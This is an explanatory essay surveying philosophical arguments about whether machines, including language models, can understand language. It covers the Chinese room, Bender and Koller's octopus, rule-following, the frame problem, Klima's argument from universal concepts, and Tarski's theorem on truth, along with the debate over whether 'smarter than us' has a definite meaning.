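# Can human understanding of language be mechanised, and is "smarter than us" well defined?

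## The two claims and the terms they use

In 1637 René Descartes considered whether a machine could understand language, and in 1950 Alan Turing gave the question its modern form. It has returned with language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots. Engineers train these models to predict text and then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Philosophers, logicians, linguists and computer scientists disagree partly about machines and partly about what understanding is. In a related dispute, many people expect machines to become "smarter than us", while some philosophers and writers on technology doubt that the phrase has a definite meaning.

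The **limit claim** is that no mechanistic simulation can fully capture human understanding. A mechanistic simulation reproduces what a mind does by running a program on a machine. The **vagueness claim** is that "smarter than us" has no definite meaning, because intelligence consists of many abilities and nothing determines how to add them up.

Dagli (2018), in *Language Is Not Mechanical (and Neither Are You)*, defends the limit claim. He starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's observation that what people say is appropriate to their circumstances but not caused by them. Hardware, software and inputs cause everything a computer does, so Dagli concludes that a computer never gets anything right or wrong and never means anything. The argument assumes that nobody can mean a remark that physical causes produced. Anyone who thinks that brains are physical and that people mean what they say will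 reject that assumption. Dagli knows this, since his real target is the view that the mind is physical.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the vagueness claim in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel that remembers where it left several thousand acorns beats any human at that task. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Suppose someone lists every type of mental task, gives each a weight, and computes an overall score of 3.56 for some system. Another set of weights that is about as plausible will give a very different score, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to choose between the two sets.

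### Why the claims are independent

Kelly accepts the vagueness claim and rejects the limit claim in principle. He grants that any computing material could emulate human thinking if one ignores time and memory, and his doubts are about cost and speed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't object to the idea of machine intelligence either. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, a definition that machines could meet.

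A reader can just as easily hold the limit claim alone, because Dagli's argument has no premise about scales. Someone could accept all of it and still think that some list of examinations defines "smarter" exactly, and that a machine that means nothing by its words might be smarter than everyone alive by that definition. Some people reject both claims. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. His description was a forerunner of today's definitions of superintelligence.

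"No machine can match us" is a comparison, so someone who denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale seems to have no right to make it. But systems can be compared task by task, without weighing one task against another. One system *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. If people can do something that no machine can do, and that task is among those considered, then no machine dominates people. It does not follow that people are smarter than machines, and someone who defends both claims cannot say that they are.

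In his essay, Kelly calls "smarter than humans" meaningless, but he also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction is about dominance, which means being better at every task. It has a definite meaning once the list of tasks is fixed, and a machine could falsify it. His argument therefore works against a single overall score, but it does not show that every comparison between people and machines is meaningless.

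### Conversation as the test

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes granted that someone might build a machine that utters words, even words that fit what someone does to it, such as a cry when touched in a certain place. But he denied that any machine could arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever anyone says in its presence, which he thought even the dullest people can do. As Dagli explains, Descartes saw in speech a freedom that no mechanical process could account for, and so he placed the mind outside the material world.

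Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, kept conversation as the test but expected the opposite result. He began with the question "Can machines think?" Settling it by the ordinary use of the words would mean taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

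Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Researchers have since run versions of the game with language models and human judges. Turing also thought that people like Descartes were confident about the limits of machines because they had seen thousands of machines, all clumsy and built for one job, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He thought many of these limits came from small storage capacity.

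His paper includes an imagined oral examination in which an examiner asks a machine about its sonnet, which opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner gets the machine to agree that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds it of Christmas in a way, then objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the examiner can't be serious, and that "a winter's day" means a typical one. It has now commented on the metre, the meaning of a phrase and the examiner's sincerity. Turing invented the exchange, so it is not evidence about real machines, but it shows that he expected a good player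 of the game to be able to discuss how language is used.

### Formal systems, Turing machines and minds

A formal system is a fixed set of symbols, axioms and rules in which a clerk or a program can check every step mechanically. In a simple example, the symbols are I, + and =, the only axiom is I + I = II, and the only rule permits adding one stroke to the first group and one to the last. Applying the rule once gives II + I = III, and anyone can check that step by its shape without knowing that the strokes stand for numbers. Saariluoma and Karvonen (2023), in *Theory languages in designing artificial intelligence*, list the same ingredients for a formal language: an alphabet, rules for combining its symbols, and rules for rewriting some strings as others. They stress that a formal language has fixed meanings and refers to nothing in the actual world until somebody supplies the reference.

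A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite program. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes its parts: an unlimited paper tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table determines whether the machine writes, erases or moves along the tape, and which state comes next. Turing argued that such machines can carry out every procedure on symbols that a person can carry out by following rules, and almost everyone since has agreed. He also proved that one "universal" machine can mimic any other when given that machine's table as input, as an ordinary laptop can within the limits of its memory.

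The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is literally computation over representations, whatever material carries it out. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, calls it the main paradigm in cognitive science today and describes several versions of it. Some explain thought mainly in terms of language-like symbols, and others in terms of patterns of activity in networks of simple units.

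### Talk about talk

The toy system above cannot express the sentence "every line this system produces is a correct sum", because it has no sign for "produces" or "correct". We have to use a language outside the system, such as English, to say it. Logicians call the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. A textbook from Logic Matters uses these terms when it describes artificial logical languages in English.

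People take this kind of step all the time. Ana tastes the soup and says it is interesting. Ben replies that "interesting" is her word for "bad". Ana tells him to stop turning dinner into a vocabulary lesson. Ben asks whether that is a rule or a joke. Each reply moves the conversation up a level, from the soup to a word, then to Ben's habit of picking at words, then to what sort of remark Ana has just made about that habit. The meta-level is the standpoint from which people discuss a remark or a way of speaking itself.

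Ana *uses* the word "interesting" to describe the soup, while Ben *mentions* it, meaning he talks about the word itself. The sentence "'Aristotle' refers to Aristotle", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quotation, mentions the name and then uses it. Use and mention often occur together in ordinary speech, as *Uses of Mention* (1999), a Harvard dissertation, argues. Anyone who calls a soup "interesting" with audible quotation marks is both describing the soup and commenting on the word. Ana and Ben's exchange also involves pragmatics, the study of what a speaker conveys in a situation beyond the literal meaning of the words. Ben understood that Ana meant the soup was bad, although no dictionary gives "bad" as a sense of "interesting".

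Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, call any utterance about language metalinguistic, including "Now read it in an Irish accent". By their standard, typing "Tell me a joke" to a chatbot is metalinguistic, but asking it for the capital of France is not. Their examples differ from the logician's case because English serves as its own metalanguage, so Ana and Ben never switch to a different language as they move to higher levels.

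### The meta-level argument

One argument for the limit claim combines this everyday ability with the fact about formal systems. The argument is a reconstruction, and no single author states it in this form.

1. Speakers can make any remark, rule or frame the subject of a further remark. They quote it, treat it with irony, redefine its terms, or question the question.
2. A formal system has a fixed language, and talk about that system needs a richer one.
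3. So for every formal system there is a level of talk that speakers reach and the system does not.
4. A machine is a formal system.

Every machine therefore fails to reach some level of talk that speakers reach, so no machine captures all of human understanding.

The "any" in step 1 is an idealisation. Ana and Ben could perhaps go up another two or three levels before one of them got confused, and the claim that people can always go one level higher assumes an unlimited ability that nobody has observed. Step 2 is true of the toy system but too sweeping as a general claim. Kurt Gödel showed that a system of arithmetic can encode statements about its own proofs. Alfred Tarski's theorem does call for a richer language, but it concerns the definition of truth.

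The move to step 3 also assumes that speakers are free of the limitation that binds formal systems. Turing raised this objection to a related argument from mathematical logic. He wrote that people had proved limits for machines but had merely asserted that the human intellect has none. He added that a person who shows one machine to be wrong has outdone only that machine. There might be "men cleverer than any given machine", but there might also be other machines cleverer than those men. A supporter of the computational theory of mind will go further and argue that one of the steps must be false, because people are computing systems and do comment on their own remarks.

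Step 4 is probably the most open to objection, although it looks the safest. A Turing machine's table is a fixed set of rules, though Turing noted that applying results about logical systems to machines requires some way of describing each in terms of the other. But the step does not distinguish the rules that drive a machine from the language the machine writes in. A chatbot's program is written in a programming language, whose symbols, strictly speaking, refer to states of the computer. Its output is in English, including English about English. A limit on what the programming language can express therefore does not by itself limit what the chatbot can write.

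Saariluoma and Karvonen would disagree with this reply. They hold that programs have only the content people give them, and that its references are fixed, whereas natural language is creative and can refer to an unlimited range of things. They extend the point to neural networks, whose internal symbols they say have static meanings. But they argue from the concept of a computational language and report no test of what such networks can do with words. Turing thought that in a modest sense a machine "undoubtedly can be its own subject matter", since it might help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure.

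### Three things a machine might fail to do

The word "capture" in the limit claim is ambiguous. A machine might fail to *behave* as people do, to *work internally* as people do, or to *understand*.

Turing's game tests only behaviour. The meta-level argument also has consequences for behaviour, because if a machine cannot reach some level of talk, there should eventually be a remark that it cannot make or follow. Experiments can therefore count for or against the argument.

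Two systems can behave alike and still work differently inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ned Block objected to Turing's test on this ground, arguing that certain possible machines would pass it without coming close to genuine thought. Supporters of the computational theory of mind can accept Block's point, because they think it matters which computations take place. They add that a program could in principle carry out the same computations as a brain. Kelly, however, thinks a machine would need something very like living tissue to think in a very human way at human speed.

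Some philosophers hold that a machine might match people in behaviour and inner workings and still understand nothing. They point out that a computer simulation of the weather produces no rain. The obvious reply is that a program that simulates an adding machine really does add, so the question is whether understanding is more like rain or addition. Turing replied that if one has to be the machine to know that it thinks, then one has to be another person to know that *they* think, and everyone by convention assumes that other people do. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that AI systems understand the sentences they produce, whereas *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) defends the view that language models genuinely understand without conscious experience. Dagli's argument is also about understanding in this sense, and how well a machine talked would not affect whether the argument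 succeeds. Since no transcript could settle whether a machine understands, philosophers have mostly argued about it with imagined cases.

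## Thought experiments about rules, context and meaning

### Rules for applying rules

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who asks a pupil to start at 0 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he answers that he is going on in the same way. It is hard to find anything the teacher could say that would make misunderstanding impossible. She could explain that "add 2" means writing the next number but one, but the pupil might interpret that oddly too.

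The case leads to a regress. A rule is stated in words, and people can apply any words in more than one way. A second rule could specify how to apply the first, but it is also stated in words and has the same problem. So no rulebook, however long, fixes by itself what its words mean.

Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. A friend asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. In that case she should have said 5. Her earlier sums fit both functions, so they don't show which one she meant. She might say that she learned to count out two heaps of marbles, put them together, and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant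 *quount*, which gives 5 whenever either heap had 57 or more marbles. Kripke asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer.

A supporter of the limit claim could argue that a program is only a rulebook, so its symbols have no definite meaning, while people simply see how to go on. Durt's *From Calculus to Language Game* draws a more cautious contrast. Wittgenstein first pictured language as a calculus and later as many "language games", the flexible activities in which people use words. Durt thinks a machine could take full part in these games only by following rules creatively, which requires understanding, unlike following them rigidly. He calls this an enormous challenge but names no behaviour that a machine could never reproduce.

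The regress argument fails to separate people from machines because the regress has to stop for people too. Nobody consults an endless series of rules before adding 2. Wittgenstein answered that training and shared practice show what counts as following a rule, without further interpretation. Other philosophers say that the woman meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition does not settle which answer is *correct*. Still, dispositions explain why she answers without looking up another rule. The regress stops in the same way for a computer, whose circuits carry out an instruction without a second instruction for interpreting it.

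Kripke raised his question about machines too. A real adding machine is finite and can break down, and nobody can call an odd result a fault without knowing what the designer meant the machine to do. Physical make-up therefore doesn't settle which rule a machine is following, just as it doesn't for a person. If shared practice settles this for people, a supporter of the limit claim has to show that machines cannot join the practice, and the regress gives no reason to think they can't. The regress does show that the text of a program is not enough to give its symbols meaning. Any meaning they have comes from something else, such as how the machine works or how it fits into a community of speakers.

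### Knowing what is relevant

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, gave a much simpler example in 1960. In a short story, Little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen", and a translator must decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen. People decide at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same. He argued that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as a fantasy because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

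The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a machine with a vast encyclopedia would still need to know which facts matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its past results and its jockey, but in one race the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer could write rules for picking out the relevant facts, but those rules would hold only in certain contexts, and the machine would need more rules to recognise the contexts. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies, needs and skills, and do not have to assemble it from separate facts.

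Programmers who described the world in logical formulas ran into a version of this difficulty, called the *frame problem*. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, explain it as the problem of stating what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. When a robot moves a chair, the formulas must imply that the walls are still the same colour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw a broader problem of judging relevance, which he compared to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

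The usual reply is that all this concerns knowledge that people write down by hand, and nobody writes down what a language model knows. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (Lenci, 2023) describes how models acquire their knowledge as a side effect of predicting words in huge amounts of text. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, learned from about 499 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier systems stored one list of numbers for each word, which mixed its senses together, but newer models compute a new list each time the word occurs. "Bat" therefore gets different numbers in a sentence about something flying around a room and in one about hitting a ball, although no programmer wrote a rule to distinguish the two senses.

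Models can also use the kind of everyday knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) includes Winograd schemas among the tasks on which models succeed. In a well-known schema, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. A correct translation of Bar-Hillel's own sentence would be weaker evidence, since linguists have discussed that sentence in print for more than sixty years.

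Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong to extend his claim to every imaginable program, even if he was right about the programs of his day. A trained network still follows fixed rules, but his reason for pessimism, like Dreyfus's, was that nobody could write down the necessary knowledge, and training removes the need to. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a separate, mathematical argument that is meant to cover learned systems too.

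In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus agreed that neural networks avoid the problem of writing facts down, but he doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs. Lenci similarly thinks models lack important skills of interpretation and inference, and are unlikely to gain them without structured knowledge and the ability to use it. Dreyfus would hardly have welcomed that remedy, since he had spent two decades criticising structured knowledge. But both doubts are about how well learned systems will perform, which an argument about hand-written rules cannot settle.

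### The Chinese room

John Searle granted for the sake of argument that a program could converse perfectly. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he used the example of a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People say no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it contained a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle used the term *strong AI* for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories, and that the program explains how people understand them.

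He then imagined himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He does not know that the batches contain a story and some questions, or that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had made nearly the same point in a 1961 short story, in which a stadium full of people act as switches and memory cells to translate a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows.

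*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Searle's argument, if it works, refutes the computational theory of mind. Defenders of the theory mostly answer with the *systems reply*. They agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, scratch paper and stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle responds that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

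John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was not persuaded. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. He agrees with Searle that Mr. Hyde knows no Chinese, but contends that Dr. Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

Searle infers that the system cannot understand because it is part of a man who doesn't. This inference needs an extra premise, because a part often has a property that the whole lacks, as when a man's heart weighs 300 grams but the man doesn't. Nunes and Antunes make the gap in the argument easier to see by supposing that the rules amount to a complete simulation of a Chinese speaker, so that the man in the room is just one component. But Searle fairly objects that the only reason anyone has offered for thinking that the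 system understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that someone could describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks that a stomach understands anything. The systems reply shows that his argument is not a proof, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the system understands.

Others reply that the room lacks any connection with the world. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera and limbs, they say, its symbols would be about the things it sees and handles. Searle answers that the man could be inside the robot too. Some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he would not know this. Searle is again looking for understanding in the man, so anyone who thought that was the wrong place to look in the original room will think so here. He also notes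 that the *robot reply* gives up part of strong AI, since its supporters admit that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation.

The brain simulator reply is a harder challenge to Searle's position. Suppose the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves in the right order. He finds no understanding in the man or the pipes, because he thinks the pipes copy the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding. Yet he thinks things other than human brains could have this power. He says that people are themselves machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. Martians with a different chemistry might also think, and he compares the question of whether they could to asking whether photosynthesis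 could work without chlorophyll. So he accepts that a machine could understand, and denies only that it could do so just by running a program.

The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this reasoning, as Nunes and Antunes report. In his version, recipes are mere syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody works against anyone who infers from "the written program does not understand" that "a machine running the program does not understand". But Searle could reply that a recipe makes a cake only with the right ingredients, not with sawdust, which is close to his view of brains. Chalmers holds that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts work together. The Chinese room makes readers feel strongly that understanding, like cake, depends on more than that,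 but it provides no argument for this.

### Learning from text alone

Searle assumed that someone had already written the rules. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) asked whether a system could learn what words mean just by reading. They use *form* for anything people can observe of language, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes, and *meaning* for the relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of things speakers intend to communicate, the meaning relation is a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, and (e, i) belongs to M when a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding e means working out i. The training data of a text-only model contains members of E but none of I, so Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text will teach it M.

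Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he learns to predict B's replies very well. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself. Small talk goes smoothly. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A reads meaning into the reply. Then an angry bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has no idea what she is talking about, and Bender and Koller expect him to fail.

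Bender and Koller also give less dramatic examples. In one, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without being shown what the programs do, and is then asked to run one. In another, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous because the training data do not contain what the tests require. The models lack what researchers call *grounding*, the connection between symbols and what they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

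Bender and Koller limit their conclusion to systems that train purely on form. Some colleagues pointed out that real Java code includes unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input, and they agreed that a learner able to recognise these tests would have some grounding. They also exempt systems that learn from text together with pictures, or from data in which people have marked how one text relates to another. These exceptions matter for current chatbots because developers trained even the original ChatGPT on people's feedback about its answers, as Lenci notes, and such feedback is arguably more than form. The octopus story does not show how much grounding these additions supply.

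Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that meaning requires a link to objects. "Justice" means something but stands for no object, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. Even the objects that "postage stamp" could refer to are hard to list, because a country could have stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. Nobody has considered all the possibilities, so people cannot be relying on a list of stamps to understand the term. They understand roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, called *conceptual role semantics*, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery. Reference is one more aspect of a concept's role and matters only for some concepts.

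Text contains evidence about these relations because people with the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a study in which a text-only model recovered the main structure of the relations among colours, and another in which models needed only a few examples to match their internal relations to the real ones. If the octopus is like these models, he could learn to pick out a coconut after someone had shown him a handful of objects, because he would already have most of what he needed. Piantadosi and Hill say that he still lacks parts of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like, much as people lacked part of the concept of water before chemists discovered its composition.

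A difficulty for this view is that two words can have the same role but different referents. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences about "water", but they were talking about different liquids. *Inferentialism*, a closely related theory, explains meaning by the inferences people draw. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even an inferentialist needs some interaction with the world, because a remark like "this is a cat" has to connect what people see with what they go on to say and do. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this for words like "cat". Their theory is most convincing for words like "justice" and least convincing for words like "coconut",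 the kind of word used in the octopus story.

Another reply is that words do need a link to objects, but their history can provide it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It falsely credits him with proving arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. Luke texts this to a friend, while some ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel rather than Peano, but his word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

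Similarly, in an example from Putnam, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech. Their words refer to the right trees partly because of the words' history and partly because speakers defer to experts. A language model learns from words with the same histories, so its lack of experience with trees or mathematicians doesn't by itself stop its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the speech community. Membership might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models have one. They warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learns to chat, most people would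 say that he can refer to Peano.

But Izzy is human, and readers may credit him with intentions for that reason alone. The argument also concerns whether the model's *words* refer, which Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish from whether the model itself refers to anything. The words in an encyclopedia refer even though the encyclopedia understands nothing. By the same reasoning, the Chinese symbols that leave Searle's room presumably refer to hamburgers, although the man inside doesn't know this. Mandelkern and Linzen have a good answer to the claim that form alone cannot yield reference, but whether a model understands its words is a separate question.

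The dispute remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists conceptual role and inherited reference as two replies to the sceptics. It also includes Ellie Pavlick's 2023 proposal that researchers examine the representations inside models to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. The same work cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, though opinion may have shifted since.

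Pavlick's proposal would turn part of the dispute into an experimental question, but the two sides would first have to agree on what structure counts, which could be hard. For example, Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers matched words across languages using only separate texts in each, with no dictionary, as evidence that text carries meaning. Bender and Koller discuss similar work on translation and admit that, if it became accurate enough, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding.

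### Universal concepts and the immaterial mind

Gyula Klima's argument starts from a more basic question, how anyone comes to have a concept. Klima (2022), in *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural*, lists four features of natural language: generativity (its grammar generates endlessly many sentences from a finite vocabulary), compositionality (the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts), productivity (speakers can add new simple words for new simple concepts) and malleability (speakers can give old words new meanings at will). His example of malleability is the word itself, which comes from the Latin for "hammer" and which he has extended from metals to meanings. Klima holds that an AI system can use a language with generativity and compositionality, but can never use one with all four features. If he is right, machines lack the power to redefine terms, which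 the meta-level argument attributes to speakers.

His reason comes from the medieval philosopher and theologian Thomas Aquinas. Someone who looks at a snowball sees this white, round thing, here and now, by means of a pattern of activity spread across the retina. The concept *round* is different, because it applies to every round thing, including those nobody has seen. Klima reduces the argument to three lines:

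1. If a natural representation is material, it represents a singular thing.
2. Some of the intellect's natural representations are universal, and so not singular.
3. Therefore some of the intellect's natural representations are not material.

The word "natural" excludes written words, which are material and yet apply to many things. Klima says their universality comes from the concepts of the people who use them. A computer is entirely material, so any universality in it also comes from human concepts. It can recombine those concepts, perhaps very fast, but it will never form a new one.

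The reasoning is valid, and most people will grant that they have universal concepts, so the dispute is about the premise that material representations are singular. John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, attacked that premise with the example of a thirsty horse. The horse's thirst is bodily, yet it is not a desire for a particular bucket of water, and the horse drinks whatever water it finds first.

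Klima replies that Buridan has confused indifference with universality. A snapshot of an egg may look like a thousand other eggs, but it is still a picture of the one egg that was photographed. It may also look just like a marble egg, whereas a universal concept covers all possible eggs and excludes fakes. A horse that reacts in the same way to every bucket needs no such concept, just as water needs no concept of fire to put out any small fire.

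This is a reasonable answer to Buridan, but it does not establish the premise, because other material things might be universal even if a snapshot is not. Klima's reason for the premise is that material representations are singular because of their causal histories. That is plausible for a snapshot, which came from a single egg. But a brain or neural network that has learned from thousands of eggs has no single egg in its history that its representation could be a picture of.

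Klima argues that the brain cannot do the abstracting, because physical processing can only strip detail away, while real abstraction also gains information about things of the same kind that nobody has met. But researchers train neural networks to handle new cases. Piantadosi and Hill mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often places a protein's parts correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. Klima could reply that this universality also comes from people, who chose the data and interpret the results. But if he says that about every success, nothing a machine did could count against his view, and the premise would rest entirely on Aquinas's account of the intellect. His argument leaves cognitive science with the real problem of explaining how experience of particular things produces concepts that apply to everything of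 the same kind, but it does not show that no physical process could produce them.

### What an imagined case can settle

A thought experiment can test whether two ideas are the same. If the Chinese room is coherent, then "understands Chinese" does not mean the same as "answers as a Chinese speaker would". Luke's text message shows that someone can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. These results are about what our concepts allow and do not depend on whether computers exist.

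These thought experiments are not evidence of what a machine will do, because whoever invents the case also decides how it ends. Searle stipulates that a system that only shuffles symbols answers every question perfectly, while Bender and Koller stipulate that theirs fails when asked for help with a bear attack. Both outcomes are easy to imagine, but that doesn't tell us which to expect. Durt similarly complains that readers of the Chinese room argue about whether the man understands and overlook the rulebook, which nobody has shown to be possible.

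Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on a real model, typing it into a demonstration of GPT-2 in December 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" That was evidence about GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, and learning about a later model requires testing it too. Testing can only cover machines that exist, so a supporter of the limit claim would need something closer to a mathematical proof to rule out every possible machine.

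## Theorems about levels of language, and the argument from Gödel

The second step of the meta-level argument is that talking about a formal system requires a richer language than the system's own. This resembles a theorem that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published in 1933. The third step is that speakers reach a level of talk that the system does not. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove something similar in 1961, using Kurt Gödel's work. Nobody seriously disputes the theorems, but there is disagreement about what they imply about people.

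### The liar sentence and Tarski's theorem

If the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Banning sentences that refer to themselves with the word "this" would not remove the paradox, because the philosopher W. V. Quine found a version without that word: "Yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation. The sentence quotes a phrase and then uses it, and appending the phrase to its own quotation produces the same sentence.

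Arithmetic allows the same trick with numbers. Logicians assign a number to each symbol and from these compute a single code number for each sentence, written ⌜A⌝ for the sentence A. Facts about sentences then become facts about numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, it follows that for any arithmetical formula P(x) there is a mechanical way to build a sentence D for which the system proves

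D ↔ P(⌜D⌝).

In other words, D is true exactly when its own code number has the property P. Logicians call this result the diagonalization lemma.

Suppose the language had a formula True(x) that worked as a truth predicate, so that True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A held for every sentence A. The lemma, applied to "not True(x)", supplies a liar sentence L with L ↔ not True(⌜L⌝). But the truth predicate gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so L ↔ not L, a contradiction. So no consistent system with classical logic and enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. A definition of truth for that language has to be given in a richer metalanguage, a definition of truth for the metalanguage needs a third language, and so on.

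This supports step 2 for truth, but for little else. The relation "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is arithmetical, so a system can express a great deal about its own proofs. For each number n, ordinary arithmetic even has a formula that picks out the true sentences among those with at most n alternating layers of "for all" and "there is". *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) makes heavy use of these partial definitions of truth. The only thing missing is a single formula that covers sentences with any number of layers. A remark about a formal system that the system itself cannot express would therefore have to be about truth in general, whereas Ana and Ben's remarks over the soup were about wording and rules.

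### English as its own metalanguage

Tarski regarded everyday language as universal, not as a tower of languages. If people can speak meaningfully about something at all, they can do so in everyday language. That includes everyday language itself, since English has quotation marks and the word "true". But this also lets speakers construct the liar sentence, and Tarski doubted that anyone could use "true" consistently in everyday language while keeping the ordinary laws of logic. He limited his definition of truth to formal languages.

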